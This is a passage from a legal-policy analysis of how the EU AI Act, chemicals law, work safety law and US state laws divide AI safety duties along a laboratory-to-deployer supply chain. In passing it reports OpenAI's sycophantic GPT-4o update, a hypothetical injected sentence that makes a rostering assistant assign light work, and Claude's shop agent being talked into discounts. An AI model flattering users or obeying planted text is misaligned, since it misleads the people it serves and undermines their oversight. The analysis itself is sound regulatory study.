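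The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Developers that sign it agree to publish a contact point for downstream firms and to answer their requests for further necessary information within fourteen days, barring exceptional circumstances. Signing is voluntary, and according to the Council's text, such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. Like Australia's section 22(5), the commitment helps only integrators that know what information to request.

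Article 25(4) relies on contracts instead. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies it with an AI model, tool or component must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The agreement must enable the provider to comply fully with the Act. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may draft voluntary model terms. Firms that give away tools under an open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A small software firm may still have to accept the laboratory's standard terms, as Cobbe and colleagues found with AI services generally.

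The Omnibus made one information duty much more specific. If the warehouse company has no rostering product and uses a general office assistant to plan its shifts, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system by changing the assistant's purpose. Article 25(2) then obliges the firm that originally sold the assistant to help. Under the amended article, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing. This is closer to section 22(4) than anything in Annex XII is. But unlike work safety law, the article exempts the original firm if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do in a single sentence in the terms of use.

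Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 26(7) also requires an employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. This duty is much weaker than the one in section 47 because it does not require the company to consult the pickers, although other EU or national rules may.

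### One hazard down the chain and back up

Suppose the laboratory's tests show that its model usually respects numerical limits, such as eleven hours between shifts, but breaks them in about one roster in fifty when the request also stresses urgency. The table traces this finding along the chain. The columns for work safety and chemicals law show what those laws would require if a model were a machine or a solvent. Whether software can count as plant is a separate question.

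| Message | Australian model Act | British Act, section 6 | REACH | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory to software firm, at supply | Purpose, test results, conditions | Use, conditions | Safety data sheet, if hazardous | Model documentation and a written agreement |
| Software firm to warehouse, at supply | Purpose, test results, conditions | Use, conditions | Its own sheet, if hazardous | Instructions for use |
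| Laboratory to software firm, new hazard | On request, or by consultation | Yes, if serious | Yes, without delay | Documentation kept up to date, no duty to send an alert |
| Software firm to warehouse, new hazard | On request, or by consultation | Yes, if serious | Yes, without delay | Yes, if the system breaches the Act |
| Warehouse to pickers | Consultation | None | Access to the sheet | Notice before use |
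| Warehouse to software firm | Consultation | None | Yes | Yes, for a risk or serious incident |
| Software firm to laboratory | Consultation | None | Yes | None |

The one-in-fifty result might not get from the laboratory to the software firm. A rule like section 22(4) would require the laboratory to pass it on because it is a test result. Under the AI Act, disclosure would depend on the laboratory deciding that the firm could not have a good understanding of the model's limitations without it, or on the firm asking. If the firm does receive the result, it should have to tell the warehouse company under Article 13, since the result describes a known circumstance that may endanger health. The pickers would learn that a computer now plans their shifts, but not necessarily that it sometimes leaves them too little time to sleep.

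Suppose a warehouse picker finishes at eleven at night in December, finds that the rostering system has scheduled her for six the next morning, and complains to her supervisor. Here the AI Act is stricter on the warehouse company than work safety law is, because once the company has reason to see a risk, it must both report it and suspend the system. That strictness may work against the rule's purpose. In the busiest week of the year, a manager will be tempted to correct the one roster quietly instead of filing a formal report, and can tell himself that one bad roster does not yet give the company reason to see a risk.

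The trigger has another gap, because it covers only risks from use "in accordance with the instructions". If the warehouse company had skipped the supervisor's check, its duty to report a mere risk would be doubtful, although it would still have to report a serious incident. Under Article 34 of REACH, a user must report a new hazardous property however it was using the substance. The REACH rule seems better, because people who ignore instructions are often the first to discover the risks of doing so.

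Suppose the company reports the problem anyway, and the software firm adds the few lines of code needed to reject short rests. Under Article 20, if the firm has reason to think the system did not conform to the Act, it must correct the system and inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system conforms but still presents a risk, the firm has a narrower duty to investigate with the deployer that reported it and inform the authorities. A tool that keeps breaking rest periods would probably fail the Act's requirements on risk management or accuracy, so the firm should usually have to tell the other warehouses about the problem.

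The AI Act does not oblige a software firm that receives an incident report to send it on to the firm that trained the model, so other companies that use the same model, for example to schedule nurses or lorry drivers, may get no warning either. The Code of Practice helps a little. Signatories with the most powerful models commit to telling downstream firms and users about any channels for reporting serious incidents, but the software firm does not have to use them. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires information to be passed "to the next actor or distributor up the supply chain", and the AI Act could borrow that wording almost unchanged.

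### Hazards that appear after supply

Unlike a press, a model that runs on the developer's own computers can change overnight. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its ChatGPT assistant at the time. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

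On 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had changed the signals used to reward the model in training, partly by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together these changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and released the update. It did not announce the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce updates proactively in future, and to describe the known limitations of smaller updates as well as major ones.

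In that case OpenAI controlled both the model and the product. Suppose a similar update reached the model behind the rostering assistant. Last week, when a supervisor asked for the fast team again, the assistant pointed out that the team had worked late. This week it praises his planning and books them. The software firm has changed nothing, and its own test results, all from the month before, still show a pass.

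The duties to warn about a hazard would not have helped on the first day, because the laboratory did not know of one. Section 6(1)(d) of the British Act applies when a serious risk becomes known, and REACH's rule applies when new information on hazards becomes available. The software firm needed a few days' notice of the change itself, so that it could test the new version on its own rosters. The AI Act does not expressly require that notice. Article 53 requires the laboratory to keep its documentation current, but the laboratory could meet that duty by updating it on the afternoon of the switch. A software firm can ask for advance notice in its written agreement under Article 25(4), or stay on a dated version of the model if the laboratory offers one. Both options depend on the terms the firm can get.

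The Omnibus adds a complication. Under the Act's transitional rule, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Under the Council's text, the relevant date is the sale of the first unit. If the software firm lawfully sells one copy of the assistant before 2 December 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it can keep selling the product to new warehouses without additional obligations. The text does not specify whether a new version of the underlying model would count as a significant design change. If it does not, a product could remain exempt while running on a model developed after the exemption began.

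### A safety case in modules

Engineers in aviation and other hazardous industries have long used safety cases to record who relies on whom. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, propose building a safety case for AI from modules. One module covers the whole system in its setting, including human oversight and backup controls. Another covers the model as trained and tested for a specific purpose. A third covers the underlying general-purpose model, with evidence mostly from capability tests and from experts who try to make it misbehave. All the modules sit under an ethical argument about how to balance safety against aims such as fairness and privacy.

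In the warehouse example, the laboratory would write the module on the general model, and the software firm would write the module on rostering. The warehouse company would write the argument for its own site, including the risks from forklifts and to the worker with the bad shoulder. To support its claim that nobody works on too little rest, it would cite the software firm's claim that the code rejects short gaps between shifts. The software firm would cite the laboratory's test results to support its claim that rosters are otherwise sound. If the laboratory replaces the model, everyone can see which claims have lost their support.

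British law already allows something like this. Under section 6(6) of the 1974 Act, a firm need not repeat tests that someone else has carried out, in so far as it is reasonable to rely on the results. The modular case would make it possible to check whether that reliance is reasonable, because the results would be available.

The difficult part is linking the modules. A laboratory knows about general weaknesses, such as a model doing worse on data unlike its training data, but the warehouse company needs to know whether the December rush is unlike that data. McDermid and colleagues suggest that laboratories describe classes of deviation from intended behaviour. People downstream can then turn these into concrete questions, using the prompt words with which chemical engineers review a plant. "Omission" might lead them to ask whether a roster could lack a first-aider, and "too much" whether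 a picker could be given three heavy aisles in a row. McDermid and colleagues call the linkage speculative and leave it as a research problem.

They also have a practical reason for caution. Car makers' standards allow a supplier to analyse a component outside any particular vehicle, and in their experience this is hard, because the supplier has to consider every way a customer might use the part. An electric motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and the hazards differ. A language model has far more uses than a motor, so the laboratory's module can only ever supply a modest part of the argument. In the tests published at the time, which McDermid and colleagues compared, attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded tens of per cent of the time, while traditional safety targets might allow one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours.

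Modules can also hide a shared weakness. If the software firm uses a second AI model to check the first one's rosters, and both come from the same laboratory or learned from the same data, they may make the same mistake. McDermid and colleagues raise this concern about AI systems that guard other AI systems. The warehouse company could discover the problem only if it were told which model each module uses. The few lines of ordinary code have an advantage over a second AI model as a checker, since they cannot share the first model's blind spots.

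### Secrecy, security and too much paper

Developers can object that a duty to disclose would force them to hand their trade secrets to customers, some of whom are competitors. Article 53 of the AI Act protects intellectual property and confidential business information, and Article 25(5) does the same for Article 25(2) and (3). Article 25(3) is about product manufacturers and requires no disclosure, so the reference may be a drafting slip for Article 25(4). A better reply is that developers can disclose hazards without disclosing how they made the product, as chemical suppliers already do. A safety data sheet names the hazardous ingredients of a mixture, usually with a range for the amount of each, but leaves out the full recipe. Likewise, a developer can tell customers that its model "breaks rest limits in about one roster in fifty when the request stresses urgency", which may be embarrassing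 but reveals no trade secret about how the model was trained.

Annex XII seems odd because it covers architecture, size and the origin of training data, which a developer would most want to protect and the rostering firm could hardly use. It omits failure rates, which the firm could use immediately. The objection is therefore stronger against the documentation the Act now requires than against a duty to report hazards.

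Information about security flaws is harder to share safely. If a picker finds that a certain sentence in the notes field of a leave request makes the assistant give him light work for a month, and the laboratory sends that sentence to every firm that builds on its model, somebody will leak it. Usually the laboratory can describe the condition and the remedy without the exact words, for example by telling integrators to keep staff's free text away from the part of the system that assigns work. But a firm that has written a filter against such sentences needs real examples to test it. A reasonable rule would let the laboratory delay the details until it had a fix, and give them earlier, in confidence, to firms that could show they needed them. The delay would need a time limit, since a laboratory could easily use security as an excuse to withhold information.

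The last complaint is that a laboratory that alters its models every few weeks could send its customers too many notices, and people who receive forty warnings a month stop reading them. Chemicals law limits the volume by having suppliers mark what has changed and write only to recent customers, and by having each firm adapt its supplier's sheet to its own product. Britain's threshold of a "serious" risk also keeps out trivial news. Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions that are both concise and complete, which is a fair aim but hard to meet. The risk of filtering is that a firm in the middle may drop a warning that matters. The software firm might read "may break numerical limits", think of invoices, and leave the warning out of the instructions for rosters.

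Reports from users need a lower threshold than warnings from developers, because a short rest period on one warehouse's roster may look like a typing error but come from a fault in the model that shows only across many warehouses. To keep the paperwork light, the software firm could send the laboratory a monthly count of the rosters its code had rejected, with the reason for each rejection.

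## How AI laws assign duties by role

Under work safety law, every firm that can influence the guard on a press has its own duty over that guard. The EU AI Act instead assigns duties by defined role. A firm has the duties of its role and generally no others, so the duties of the laboratory, the software firm and the warehouse company depend largely on which definitions each one meets.

### The three main roles in the EU AI Act

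The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) uses "provider" for two roles. The provider of a general-purpose model puts the model on the EU market, as the laboratory does in the warehouse case. The provider of an AI system develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, as the software firm does. A deployer, as defined in *Article 3* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), is a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. Importers and distributors have lighter duties, mostly to check that the provider has met its own. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act has no separate role for fine-tuners, so the Commission later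 had to work out which role they fall under.

A model provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Models released under an open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. Providers of such models must also test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

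These extra duties would do little for the pickers. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Code of Practice requires every signatory with such a model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, but a risk qualifies only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale along the chain. A tendency to miscount the hours between shifts could spread widely, but weak models have it too, so it would not qualify. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, found that providers of models without systemic risk have no comparable duties to monitor them after release.

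The provider of a high-risk system has the most duties. In the rostering example, the provider would be the software firm, which may well be the smallest of the three companies. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, build in logging and human oversight, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and run a quality management system. Before selling the product, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For employment tools such as the rostering assistant, it does this assessment itself, without an outside body. Once the product is on sale, it must monitor the product and correct faults.

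Besides following the instructions, the warehouse company, as deployer, must keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also ensure that its input data are relevant and representative, but only as far as it controls them. This last rule resembles the Australian test of capacity to influence and control, applied to a single task.

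Most of these duties are specific tasks, and a firm can complete them without preventing a bad outcome. Article 9 comes closest to a general safety duty, because it requires the system provider to reduce foreseeable risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. The laboratory has no matching duty over rosters, and the warehouse company's duty is mainly to follow instructions. Under section 19 of the model WHS Act, by contrast, following the software firm's instructions would not excuse the company for a dangerous roster, although the instructions would be evidence of what it could reasonably have done.

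### How a firm changes role

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one that stays high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A dealer that sells the rostering assistant under its own logo would meet the first condition. The warehouse company would meet the second if it retrained the assistant to set productivity targets, because the Act counts a change as substantial when it was not planned for in the original assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

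The original provider then stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". It must still cooperate with the new provider, which takes on the main duties. Under work safety law, by contrast, a factory that cuts a larger opening in a machine's guard takes on a designer's duties, but the original designer keeps its own.

Replacing the provider is reasonable when the new firm has rebuilt the product, since the software firm cannot vouch for a system that someone else retrained without telling it. It is less reasonable when the new firm has only rebranded the product, because the code stays the same but the role passes from the firm that understands it to one that may not. The article reduces this problem by letting the two firms agree to leave the duties where they were. But a large software firm can also use this freedom to leave the duties with a small dealer, which is the kind of bargain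 that section 272 of the model Act voids.

The warehouse company in the earlier example becomes the provider of a high-risk system by changing the purpose of a general office assistant, using it to plan shifts. However, Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, from the instructions to the contract. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

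On that reading, an assistant sold without a proper exclusion is already high-risk, so its seller is the provider and the warehouse company is just a deployer. If the seller does exclude such uses properly, the warehouse company becomes the provider and would have to assess the product, but the exclusion will usually also exempt the seller from helping. The duty to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" would then seldom apply when customers change a general assistant's purpose, although it would still apply after a rebranding or a substantial modification.

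The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching the cooperation duties. In *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend those duties to general-purpose model providers and make breaches sanctionable. The final text lists AI models among the things that a supplier's written agreement must cover, and allows fines for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. The Commission must also write guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles, so the guidelines will have much to clarify.

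### When a modifier becomes a model provider

Article 25 covers AI systems. The Act leaves open whether a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes a model provider, which the European Commission addresses in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), this depends on whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modifier used more than one third of the computation that went into training the original model.

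Suppose the laboratory used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its model. The line is then 10²⁵. The software firm has five years of rosters, which come to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and it runs the training over them three times, making 150 million tokens in all. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per token for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside the model. If the model has 200 billion parameters, the sum is:

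6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 1/55,000 of the threshold. To cross it, the firm would have to train on more than eight trillion tokens, which no warehouse's records could supply.

Laboratories often keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines include a fallback threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives it as one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The software firm's fine-tuning would come to less than one per cent of even the lower figure, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

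A firm that crossed the threshold would owe a model provider's duties only for its modification, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. The test does not apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. In practice, almost no firm that adapts a large model for its own business will become a model provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) therefore also covers how providers and licensees can divide responsibility by contract.

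The test is easy to apply, and it spares many small firms from writing model documentation they are badly placed to write. However, it measures only how much computation the training used, and a small amount of training can do a lot of harm. If the old rosters routinely put early shifts after late ones, 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations may be enough to teach the model to do the same. The software firm would not have a model provider's duty to tell anyone what it had changed, although its duties as a system provider would cover the resulting product. A better test would keep the compute threshold and add a check for whether the change created a new risk or made an existing one worse.

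A firm can also become a model's provider without training anything. If a developer outside the EU has explicitly excluded use of its model in the EU, and a software firm builds the model into a product it sells there anyway, the guidelines treat the software firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to document the model without having seen its internals.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

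Much of this does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 in the listed fields, including employment, and from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

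The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the system provider's duties, the deployer's duties in Article 26 and the rules on role changes in Article 25. It did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers, which are in another chapter. Until December 2027, the laboratory is therefore the only one of the three firms in the warehouse case with substantial safety-related duties under the Act. The Act's prohibitions and some transparency rules bind the other two, and the warehouse company still has its ordinary duties as an employer.

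The Omnibus also took machinery out of the general scheme. If the maker of the press added a camera and an AI model to stop the machine when a hand came near, the AI Act's high-risk chapter would no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment says these must reflect the technical requirements for high-risk systems and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but it does not list Article 25 or Article 26. The factory's duties over the smart guard will therefore come mainly from work safety law, as perhaps will the rules on modifying it.

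### State laws in the United States

Three American states regulate the developers of frontier models but not the organisations that deploy them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A risk is catastrophic, broadly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

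New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Act uses the same revenue figure, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois SB 315 takes effect on the same day and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

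This design makes sense for catastrophic risks, because few firms can train such models and a dangerous capability is easier to deal with at those firms than in each customer's product. But the software firm and the warehouse company have no duties under any of the three laws, and a roster that wears out six pickers falls far below the threshold of concern.

Colorado's 2024 Act required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it required annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the state scrapped the law before it could take effect on 30 June 2026, although the clause repealing it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on 14 May 2026 and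 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes.

The new Act drops the duty of care but keeps disclosure duties. Developers must give deployers documentation, including known limitations, and notify them of material updates within a reasonable time. Deployers must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as one on hiring, lending or housing. After an adverse decision, the deployer must explain the system's part in it within 30 days and offer human review on request, as far as is commercially reasonable. Only the state attorney general enforces these rules, and the legislature allowed for an additional 0.4 of a full-time post for this work.

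Two definitions limit which firms and systems the Act covers. A firm that makes a component is not a developer if it had no "actual knowledge" that someone built the component into a decision system, and did not modify or market the finished system itself. A laboratory that never looks at what its customers do is better protected than one that checks. The test in work safety law includes what a firm *ought* to know, which removes that advantage. The Act also excludes "routine scheduling" and "workflow management" where they do not materially influence matters such as pay or selection for a job. The rostering assistant would probably be excluded if it only decided who lifts what, but might not be if it cut somebody's hours.

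If a person sues for unlawful discrimination, the court decides how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. A contract term that makes one of them cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts is void, unless the developer documented its product properly and the deployer used it in a way the developer had not intended or contracted for. Firms may still insure themselves against these claims.

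### The laws against four features of work safety law

The table compares these laws with the model WHS Act on the four features that matter most for dividing duties.

| Law | Concurrent duties | Bar on transfer | Allocation by control | Duty to consult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian model WHS Act | Yes, each in full | Yes, contrary terms are void | Yes | Yes, with other duty holders and workers |
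| EU AI Act | Partly. Each role has its own duties, but a new system provider replaces the old one | No general bar. After rebranding, a contract can reallocate the duties | Mostly by role, with exceptions such as input data | No. Firms must cooperate and employers must inform workers |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | No, only developers have duties | Hardly arises with one duty holder | By the developer's size and the model's scale | No |
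| Colorado 2024 Act (replaced) | Yes, reasonable care by developer and deployer | None stated | By role | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Partly. Separate disclosure duties, and both can be liable for discrimination | Partly. Some indemnities are void | By intended use and relative fault | No |

The last column has the fewest entries. None of these laws requires the laboratory, the software firm and the warehouse company to discuss a hazard they share, or anyone to ask the pickers about it. The EU's cooperation duties come closest, but they exist to help a provider comply with the Act, so a hazard that no requirement covers may never come up.

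The lack of a bar on transferring duties matters less in the EU because a regulator enforces them and, apart from the rebranding rule, a provider could not normally escape a fine by pointing to a contract with its customer. The difference in the first column matters more. A work safety inspector can choose among several firms answerable for one hazard, but under the AI Act an inspector has to establish which firm is the provider, and a firm with good lawyers may have structured its role to avoid that status.

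Fixed roles have an advantage over the Australian approach. A software firm can read Article 16, which lists the system provider's duties, and know what it must produce before it sells anything. The Australian tests of "reasonably practicable" and "capacity to influence and control" provide no such list, and a new firm in a new industry could spend a good deal on lawyers before it knew what it had to do. Work safety law eases this with codes of practice. The model Act also has roles, such as importer and installer, so the choice is whether one firm's duty should end when another's begins.

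### AI agents and the limits of roles

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over time by taking actions and using tools, with limited human oversight. The warehouse company might replace its assistant with an agent that reads the orders, writes the rosters, messages staff and asks a labour-hire agency for extra pickers when the warehouse is short of them. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act. Only some are high-risk, because the classification depends largely on the purpose their provider intended, and a general agent can be used almost anywhere.

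AI agents make it easy for one company to become both provider and deployer. If a warehouse manager connects the laboratory's model to the attendance records and the messaging system and sets it to work, the company has put a system into service for its own use. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will hold both roles and will owe a conformity assessment for a tool the manager may not think needs one. It will have the provider's duties but none of the laboratory's knowledge of the model.

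A laboratory can also sell a finished agent built on its own model. The Omnibus simplifies supervision in this case. When one corporate group provides both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office supervises them and any deployers inside the group, with some exceptions. National authorities still supervise other deployers, so an investigation into the warehouse's agent could involve two regulators.

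*Regulating AI Agents* opens with a case of failures that were hard to predict. Anthropic set its model Claude to run a small shop from a vending machine in its own office. Claude found suppliers and stocked what people wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. A later version did much better there, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a games console. Rules that depend on testing a product before sale assume that results in one place are a fair guide to results in another, but this agent's results changed with its setting and the people around it.

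In other situations, no role fits well. An agent may find and use an outside service while it is running, such as another company's travel-time calculator. If the agent chose the tool itself, nobody has signed the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires with a tool's supplier. An agent told to cut overtime might also drift into a listed high-risk use by ranking pickers by speed and assigning tasks accordingly. Article 25(1)(c) applies when a firm modifies the system's intended purpose, and it is doubtful that any firm did so here. The draft guidelines on foreseeable use might apply to the original provider, but only if its own materials pointed to that use.

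Gardhouse and colleagues trace such problems to the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that distinct human actors hold distinct roles. They argue that some risks are best handled once in the model, for example by limiting how far it can reproduce sensitive training data, since otherwise every firm that builds an agent must add its own safeguard. Other risks arise only from a particular combination of tools and workplace, so firms must keep managing them during use. Gardhouse and colleagues regard the amended Article 25(2) as a partial answer to that. They also argue that rules built around individual models and systems will probably miss risks that arise in deployment, that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of responsibility spread among many parties, and that occasional checks do not equip regulators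 to oversee agents and intervene when necessary.

The diagnosis is persuasive, but better monitoring by regulators would not catch every hazard of this kind. Suppose the labour-hire agency also has an agent. A picker finishes a shift for another client at ten at night. The agency's agent offers her to the warehouse for six the next morning, because its rest rule counts hours separately for each client. The warehouse's agent has no record of the earlier shift and accepts. Each system works as its provider described, so a regulator monitoring only one of them would see nothing wrong. Only someone who compared both sets of records would see the hazard. Under section 46 of the model WHS Act, the agency and the warehouse company would have to consult each other about it, because both owe the picker a duty.

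## What economic models and legal theory say about placing duties

Either the labour-hire agency or the warehouse company could have caught the picker's short rest by asking the other for its records. Economists usually place such a duty on whoever could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, a party they call the cheapest cost avoider. The idea comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 work. It is a good guide when one firm's precaution can replace another's. But many hazards in an AI supply chain need precautions from two firms at once, and then a duty on the cheapest avoider alone can fail to prevent the harm.

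### The cheapest cost avoider

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) explain in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that the principle is appealing because it gives somebody a reason to prevent the accident and keeps two parties from duplicating the same protection. In the warehouse case, the software firm can write a rest-period rule once for all its customers, while every warehouse would need a supervisor to check every roster. If either precaution alone is enough, the software firm should be the one to act.

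Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call care "alternative" when more care by one party makes the other's care less useful. In one of their examples, someone is drowning in a river with a bystander on each bank, and only one bystander needs to jump in. In cases of joint care, each party's care makes the other's more useful.

Suppose the model tends to give heavier work to pickers with certain names. The laboratory could find the pattern and report it at a cost of 5, and the software firm could build a filter at a cost of 10. The expected harm is 100 if neither acts and 95 if only one does, because a filter is of little use if the firm does not know what to filter. If both act, the harm falls to 5 and the total cost, including that harm, is 20, which is the best outcome. But if the law makes the software firm alone pay for the harm, building a filter costs it 10 and saves it 5, so it does nothing.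 The laboratory has no reason to act either, and the harm stays at 100.

In theory, the software firm could buy the laboratory's findings, which would be worth up to 85 to it, but it would have to know that they existed, and the laboratory would have to be willing to sell them. The principle itself is ambiguous in a related way. It can mean choosing the party best placed to weigh the costs and benefits of a precaution, which here is the laboratory, or the party best placed to act on the answer, which here is the software firm.

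Even when a precaution by either party would be enough, a court may apply the principle badly. The parties choose their precautions before the accident, often without knowing each other's costs, while the court can compare those costs afterwards. As a result, neither party can predict whom the court will blame. Each party's care also lowers the other's risk of a lawsuit, so each pays for all of its own care but gets only part of the benefit. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call the result a "tragedy of common safety", in which both parties take too little care.

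Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer to fine firms that fail to take a required precaution, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A firm then can't gain by hoping that another firm will take care. This supports preventive duties like those in work safety law, with two reservations. First, they assume an ideal regulator and set aside the danger that industry will capture it. Second, the problem they analyse arises mainly between parties with no contract. Their argument therefore applies more directly to the laboratory and the warehouse company, which have no contract, than to the software firm and the warehouse company, which have one and can agree who will check the rosters.

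Some harm will remain even if everyone takes reasonable care. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) ask who should pay for it. They divide Calabresi's principle into six factors, including who can avoid the risk at the lowest cost, who can cut back the risky activity at the lowest cost, and who can best bear the loss. The warehouse company can easily use the assistant less, but the laboratory can spread a loss over many customers. When the factors point to different parties, Carbonara and colleagues find that sharing the loss can work better than putting all of it on one party. Sharing need not make anyone careless, provided that a negligent party still pays in full.

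*Liability or No Liability* (Parisi, 2023) describes a stricter proposal for robots. Operators and victims would answer for their own negligence, and the manufacturer would bear all remaining losses, even if the robot had no defect. For AI, a rule like this would give the developer a reason to look for hazards that careful customers could not have found. But it would apply only after an injury, so an inspector could not use it to get a roster changed.

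### A model of two firms in sequence

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show what can happen when a regulator puts a preventive duty on only one of two firms. One firm develops a general-purpose model, and a downstream firm adapts it. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one firm or both. The firms then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the developer builds the model to a safety level β₀, and the downstream firm raises its safety to a final level β₁. Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

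In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that varies, and the payoffs are:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Downstream firm: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the two firms' costs. Each firm pays only for the safety it adds, and its cost rises with the square of that amount, so the second unit costs it three times as much as the first. Neither firm is the cheapest cost avoider for all the safety work. If c₀ and c₁ are both 1, a single firm would pay 4 to reach a safety level of 2, while two firms adding one unit each would pay 2 in total.

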